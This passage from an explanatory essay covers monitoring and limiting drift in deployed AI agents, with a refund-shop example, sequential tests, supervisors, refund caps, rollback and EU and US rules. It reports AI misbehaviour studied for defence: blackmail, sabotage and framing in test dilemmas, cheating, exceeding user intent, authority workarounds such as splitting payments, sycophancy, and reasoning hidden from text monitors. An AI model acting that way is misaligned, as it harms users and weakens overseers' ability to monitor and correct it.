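The two approaches also work together. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) send each case to one or more automated judges according to cost, then request human labels more often where those judges leave more uncertainty. They reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

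More automated judgments can't replace the human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons between pairs of answers contain no information about how much of a preference comes from quality and how much from bias. If a judge prefers longer answers, those answers may be better, or the judge may be biased toward length. A few trusted labels can test which explanation is right.

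A shortage of serious cases also makes it hard to measure how accurate an automated checker is. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its checker on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the checker missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says the checker should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

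### Looking every day without adding false alarms

The sample sizes above assume that the shop runs one test after all the checks are in, but a manager would rather look every day. If the shop tested each day's results separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Testing the running total each day would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%.

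Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. A simple one keeps a running score that starts at 1. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, it works as follows:

1. After each wrong decision, multiply the score by 0.04/0.02, which doubles it.
2. After each right decision, multiply it by 0.96/0.98, which lowers it by about 2%.
3. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

While the error rate is 2%, these changes balance out and the expected score stays at 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the manager looks. If the error rate is 4% from the start, the alarm goes off after about 400 checks on average, which takes four days.

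This score is suited to detecting a rise to 4%, but it would usually miss a rise to 2.5%. It also falls during good periods. After a month at 2%, it would typically be so low that a rise to 4% would take about four more weeks to trigger the alarm. The shop can avoid this by never letting the score drop below 1, but then it will eventually get a false alarm even if nothing changes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed tests that don't require the shop to specify the new error rate. They use confidence sequences, which are ranges that contain the true value at every moment with, for example, 95% probability. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) sets out the rule for raising an alarm as

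L > U + ε,

where L is the lower limit on the average error rate since launch, U is the upper limit on the original error rate, and ε is the increase that the shop will tolerate. With an upper limit of 2.5% and a tolerance of 1 point, the alarm would sound once the shop could be confident that the average since launch was above 3.5%.

Harmless changes in the requests do not set off this test, and it works for any kind of shift. It can also use labels that arrive late, though the alarm will then be late too. Because it tracks the average error rate since launch, it reacts slowly after a long good record. If an assistant's error rate rose from 2% to 4% after 100 days, the average would take another 100 days to reach 3%.

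*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adds an automated model's predictions to these tests. The predictions narrow the estimated range for the error rate, and the human labels correct bias in the predictions. In the paper's experiments, this method detected harmful changes sooner and more accurately than existing methods that used only labels, and than those that used no labels but made extra assumptions.

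### What users' reactions reveal

Users judge far more of an AI system's work than any auditor could, although they rarely record their judgments. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses their reactions to find failures. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then assess whether the model caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

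In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT supplied code that removed entire rows, without checking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. A reviewer who saw only the code might have missed the mistake. The judges also found some failures that the users didn't seem to notice.

More capable judges did better on a test set that human experts had rated for severity, with GPT-5 ahead of the older models o3 and o1. But OpenAI had included a higher proportion of problem conversations in that set than occurs in real use. When problems are rarer, a larger share of a judge's flags will be false alarms.

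This method is better for discovering kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are. Suppose users' moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Searching those conversations finds twice as many violations per conversation as searching the rest, but misses 82% of all violations. The search is also likely to miss failures that users enjoy, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update of 2025. In the shop, customers will complain about wrongful refusals but have little reason to report a refund they shouldn't have received.

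### When the feedback is wrong in one area

Larger samples reduce random error, but they don't correct the error that arises when people consistently misjudge a certain kind of case. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses a system that learns from comparisons between two actions when the feedback is biased in one region. In the shop, that region might be kettle claims, where staff misunderstand the warranty.

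Gaikwad considers two possible worlds that differ only in which action is better inside the region. Let α be the region's share of all cases, ε the strength of the bias, and γ the average loss from choosing the wrong world's actions. Gaikwad's result is that after n comparisons, any learner's worst-case loss is at least

(γ/4) e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε).

Artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and κ is about 8ε² for small biases. With α = 1% and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11γ after 1,000 comparisons and below 0.0001γ after 10,000, so it doesn't imply that a learner needs exponentially many labels. Gaikwad also argues that a "calibration oracle", which only identifies the cases in the biased region, would solve the problem because the learner could concentrate its questions there.

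That remedy fails under the paper's own assumptions. Suppose the right decision on kettle claims is to approve in the first world, where staff choose correctly 60% of the time, and to refuse in the second, where they choose correctly 40% of the time. Staff then say "approve" 60% of the time in both worlds. Gaikwad's proof treats the two sets of labels as different because it records whether staff chose the better action, but the learner receives only "approve" or "refuse", and those labels have the same distribution in both worlds.

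The lower bound still holds but is far too low. No number of these labels can distinguish the two worlds, so the worst-case loss stays at γ/2 or more. Knowing that kettle claims are the problem doesn't help either, because a majority of staff would vote to approve them in both worlds.

Another assumption is that feedback outside the region is no better than chance. This is unrealistic, since the shop's staff presumably judge most other claims well. More accurate feedback would help the assistant learn about those claims, but it wouldn't reveal the right answer on kettles unless the two were connected in some known way.

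The shop needs a source that doesn't share the staff's mistake, such as a warranty specialist. In Gaikwad's two-world example, one correct label from the region would settle the question. A real region would need more labels, because its cases differ and specialists also make mistakes. Even so, ten kettle claims judged by the specialist could reveal an error that the same staff would repeat in ten thousand more checks.

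## Ways to limit drift when checks are few

Once an audit finds a fault, the shop can change what the assistant learns, supervise each run as it happens, limit the harm a wrong decision can do, or control when a new version replaces the old one.

### Training on reasons

Training examples can't cover every situation a system will meet, so developers want good behaviour to carry over to the ones they didn't anticipate. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares how well several kinds of training achieve this. The test used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to the lack of tool use in Anthropic's safety training, which until then had consisted almost entirely of chat.

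They then trained copies of the model on different material:

| Further training | Tokens of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

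The researchers wanted answers with more ethical reasoning, so they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, for example to be open about its uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. The advice data differed much more from the test, because in those conversations the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks it through, without tools. Yet training on the advice data worked as well as training on the larger set of dilemmas, and used one twenty-eighth of the text.

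Most of the difference came from one step in preparing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Without the rewriting, the model still made harmful choices 19% of the time, so conversations about ethics had little effect by themselves. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right. That is plausible, but the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

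Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice did best on that audit's overall measure. Similarly, when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on test-like dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Such training is dangerous when feedback is sparse, because the developer can no longer rely on the test to detect the problem, most of which remains.

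Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the researchers don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Their audits also cover a limited set of failures.

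Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging about the same company's models. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the most obvious kind of training in Kutasov's experiments also failed to generalise.

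Results from other developers are mixed as well. OpenAI reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, including gains in subject areas left out of training, but the gains were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

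### Keeping a run on course

Drift can also begin halfway through a task, after training has ended. One simple precaution is to store the rules outside the text that the software summarises and reinsert their exact wording after each summary. In Chen's experiments, no agent broke a rule that its summary had kept. This precaution adds a little text, and it doesn't help when an agent disregards a rule it can still read, as Vaid's agents did when they copied cheats.

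Restating the goal every few steps may not be enough, because the goal being far back in the context probably wasn't the main cause of drift in the simulated investment fund. If an agent is imitating its own earlier actions, starting a new session with only the goal and the checked results may help more than a reminder. But the new session will lack anything that wasn't carried over, and it can still inherit bad work from the old one.

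Checking each subgoal before the next begins stops mistakes from spreading. The agent described earlier completes only about 37% of its hundred-step tasks because each step has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake. Suppose each task is divided into ten stages, and a check after each stage catches 90% of spoiled work, never rejects good work, and makes the agent repeat any stage that fails the check. About 9.6% of attempts at a stage go wrong, but only about 1% of the stages that pass the check are bad, so about 90% of runs succeed. This assumes that a repeated attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the last one, and that the agent can undo a failed stage, so payments and deletions have to wait until after the check.

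Another approach is to have a second model watch the run and step in. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained such a supervisor for agents that answer questions by searching. In one of their examples, an agent found the actress it needed in its first search, then made three more searches about the same film, which each looked reasonable but together no longer served the goal.

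The supervisor works in two stages. After each step it makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, which gives a number v between 0 and 1 for how much an intervention could matter now. It then goes on to the slower stage, in which it reasons and writes guidance for the agent, with a probability p given by

p/(1 − p) = [v/(1 − v)] / [τ/(1 − τ)].

The operator can adjust the threshold τ to change how often the supervisor intervenes, without retraining the supervisor. If v is 0.8, for example, the supervisor intervenes 80% of the time when τ is 0.5, but only about 17% of the time when τ is 0.95.

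To train the supervisor, the researchers took half-finished runs, tried several interventions in each, and let every version continue to the end. Suppose a run would score 0.4 if left alone, and 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2 after three different interventions. The scores change by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.2. The researchers trained the quick judgement to rank moments by this average, which counts harmful changes as well as helpful ones. They trained the slower stage to identify which interventions raise the score.

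The researchers compared steering with two other methods, in which a model either plans the task beforehand or verifies the answer at the end. The table gives average scores out of 100 on seven sets of questions, based on how closely the words of each answer matched the correct answer. The agent scored 42.7 on its own.

| Supervision | Before training the supervisor | After training |
|---|---|---|
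| Planning beforehand | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| Verifying at the end | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Steering during the run | 44.5 | 49.4 |

The trained supervisor intervened less than once per task on average. At its highest frequency, it raised the score by 17 points instead of 7. It also added 6 to 16 points to the scores of three agents built on models that were not used in its training.

A poor supervisor can make a team of agents perform worse. In a team of five, an untrained supervisor that stepped in at every handover lowered the average score by 7 points and raised the number of agent turns per task from 9 to 24. The trained supervisor raised the score by 5 points, although results got worse on two of the three sets of simpler questions.

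These experiments measured correct answers rather than drift itself. In the main test, the supervisor was a stronger model than the agent, so some of the gain may have come from better reasoning about the question. All the tasks were searches with known answers, and training used those answers as labels. A team would need reliable outcomes for many complete runs before it could train a supervisor this way. Shen and colleagues also did not test whether steering stops an agent from breaking safety rules.

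A supervisor that reads text can also miss reasoning the agent never writes down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This is one reason Lindsey wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

### Limiting what a mistake can do

Operators can also limit the damage from drift they fail to prevent. The simplest way is to let the agent take only actions that someone can undo. If Summer Yue's agent had been able to archive emails but not delete them, she could have restored her inbox, even after compaction removed her instruction.

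Suppose the shop has 500,000 dollars in reserve, and its assistant can pay refunds of any size. Paying one false claim on a bulk order for 600,000 dollars would bankrupt the shop. Retraining could teach the assistant to refuse the next such claim, but by then the shop would no longer exist. If the payment software caps the assistant's refunds at 200 dollars and sends larger ones to staff, a single bad decision costs at most 200 dollars, so the shop can absorb the loss and correct the assistant.

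The cap also gives staff time to catch fraud with only a few checks. If fraudsters obtain ten false refunds a day, the shop loses at most 2,000 dollars a day, and its reserve lasts 250 days. Staff who check 100 random decisions out of 10,000 each day will see one of these refunds about every ten days. If the fraudsters obtain 1,000 a day, the reserve lasts only two and a half days, but the first day's sample will contain about ten of them. Because small losses can still use up the reserve, the shop should also limit total payments per day.

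If 1% of requests exceed 200 dollars, the cap gives staff another 100 cases a day to decide, which doubles their work. The cap also doesn't help customers whose valid claims the assistant refuses, so they need a way to appeal.

The payment software has to enforce the refund cap, because an agent can lose or ignore an instruction. Even then, an assistant trying to complete a valid $600 refund might split it into three payments of $200, so the limit should apply to the whole order. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, describes the general problem of agents that keep a legitimate goal but find workarounds that exceed their authority. Soto proposes that the surrounding system decide whether a new action is allowed whenever the task changes materially. A material change is hard to define, because a definition that is too broad produces so many approval requests that people stop reading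 them, and one that is too narrow lets workarounds through.

The shop can also have staff decide the requests the assistant is unsure about. In the earlier example, the assistant was unsure about 1,000 requests a day and got 160 of them wrong, while it got 40 of the other 9,000 wrong. If staff decided all 1,000 and got 2% wrong, the daily total would fall from 200 errors to 60. But that takes ten times as many reviews as the audit, and tired reviewers may get more than 2% wrong. The 40 errors on requests the assistant was confident about would also remain, so staff would still need to check a random sample of those.

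Operators often widen an agent's autonomy as they grow used to it, as experienced users of Claude Code do, but familiarity is not a measurement of the error rate. The shop could instead tie each step to its audits:

| What the assistant may pay alone | Checks without a serious error before the next stage | Days at 100 checks a day | Serious-error rate this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it only recommends | 300 | 3 | Above about 1% |
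| Up to 50 dollars | 3,000 | 30 | Above about 0.1% |
| Up to 200 dollars | Checks continue | – | – |

Finding a serious error, such as a payment to the wrong person, would send the assistant back a stage. Ordinary mistakes need a separate limit, since 3,000 checks will almost always find some.

A good record at one stage doesn't guarantee good behaviour at the next. Claims for 180 dollars may differ from claims for 40, and a higher cap may attract fraudsters who had ignored the lower one. Each time the shop raises the cap, it should concentrate its checks on the newly permitted payments. It also has to restart the count when it replaces the model, so frequent updates could keep the assistant at the lowest stage indefinitely.

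### Freezing, retraining and rollback

Freezing a version prevents drift through learning and lets audit results accumulate. The frozen version should include the instructions, tools, saved memories and settings as well as the parameters, because faults can also come from outside the model. The faults in Claude in 2025 came from the systems that ran the models, and the memory bug in Claude Code came from the software around the model. A shop that rents its model from another company may not control all of these parts.

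A frozen assistant still gets worse if the world changes, so the shop needs a rule for when to retrain. A fixed schedule is easy to follow, but Vela and colleagues found that a model's age is a poor predictor of when it will fail. An alarm based on changed inputs is fast but often goes off when performance hasn't declined. Audited errors are the most direct trigger but also the slowest, so it is sensible to run extra checks when the input alarm goes off and use their results to decide whether to retrain.

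Retraining on the wrong data can make the assistant worse. Suppose it makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and staff check 100 decisions and correct the 5 mistakes they find. If the shop trains the next version on all 10,000 decisions and treats the unchecked ones as right, the data contain 495 wrong labels and 5 corrections, so the new version mostly learns to repeat the old mistakes. Training only on the 100 checked decisions avoids this but gives the new version very little to learn from.

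Even a hospital that records every outcome can end up with misleading data, because doctors act on a model's warnings, which can change those outcomes. A shop or hospital should therefore record what the system recommended and what people did in response, and keep a set of trusted labels that no version of the model trains on.

A few labels are more informative if staff use them to compare versions. The shop can run the new version on the same 10,000 requests as the old one without acting on its decisions. Suppose the two disagree on 300. Only those requests affect the comparison, and exactly one version is right on each because there are only two possible decisions. If staff check 100 of the 300 and find the new version right in 70, it makes about 300 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 120 fewer mistakes a day. With sampling error, the likely range is roughly 65 to 175, which is still a clear improvement.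 The comparison doesn't measure mistakes that both versions make. It is also less useful for agents on long tasks, because the new version's actions would have changed what happened next.

A developer should compare each new version of a model with the original as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, it may accept many small declines that add up to a large one. It should also keep old versions ready to run so that it can reverse a bad update, as OpenAI did when it rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

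Rollback can't recover a payment or undo bad advice. It also won't fix a self-updating agent if the restored version reads the same harmful memories. And if the shop has changed its refund policy since the old version was trained, rolling back will bring back the old mistakes. In that case, it may be safer to limit the agent to recommendations until a new version is ready.

### Legal duties to keep watching

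The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Under Article 72, they must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether it still complies with the Act (Springlex, 2024). The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, but the article sets no minimum number of checks and no limit on how late labels may arrive. The data may come from the organisations that use the system, so a provider may learn little if its customers don't record outcomes.

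The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's dates, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Ordinary refund decisions aren't on the list, so the shop would probably have no such duty.

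The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. If that is right, those companies must already monitor their systems for compliance with requirements that mostly won't bind them until 2028.

The amendment also gives companies more freedom in how they monitor. According to the law firm Steptoe, they must still have a monitoring system and a plan, but the European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for the plan. Instead, it must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

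In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before it releases a significant change to AI in a medical device. It can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that the plan describe each intended change, explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the change, and assess the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no further submission.

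This lets a hospital get a corrected model sooner, and it makes the manufacturer choose its tests before it sees the results. But the plan is optional, and the manufacturer proposes the data and the pass marks. If those data come from patients whom the model has already influenced, a retrained version could pass every planned test and still be worse. The plan also covers changes to the device, so it doesn't by itself reveal that a frozen model is performing worse because the patients have changed.

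The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends that organisations monitor how a system behaves in use and plan for complaints, appeals, incidents, recovery and shutdown. It does not set a sample size or an error rate at which to act. A shop could therefore say it follows the framework while counting only customers' thumbs-up ratings, which would never reveal the refunds it should not have given.
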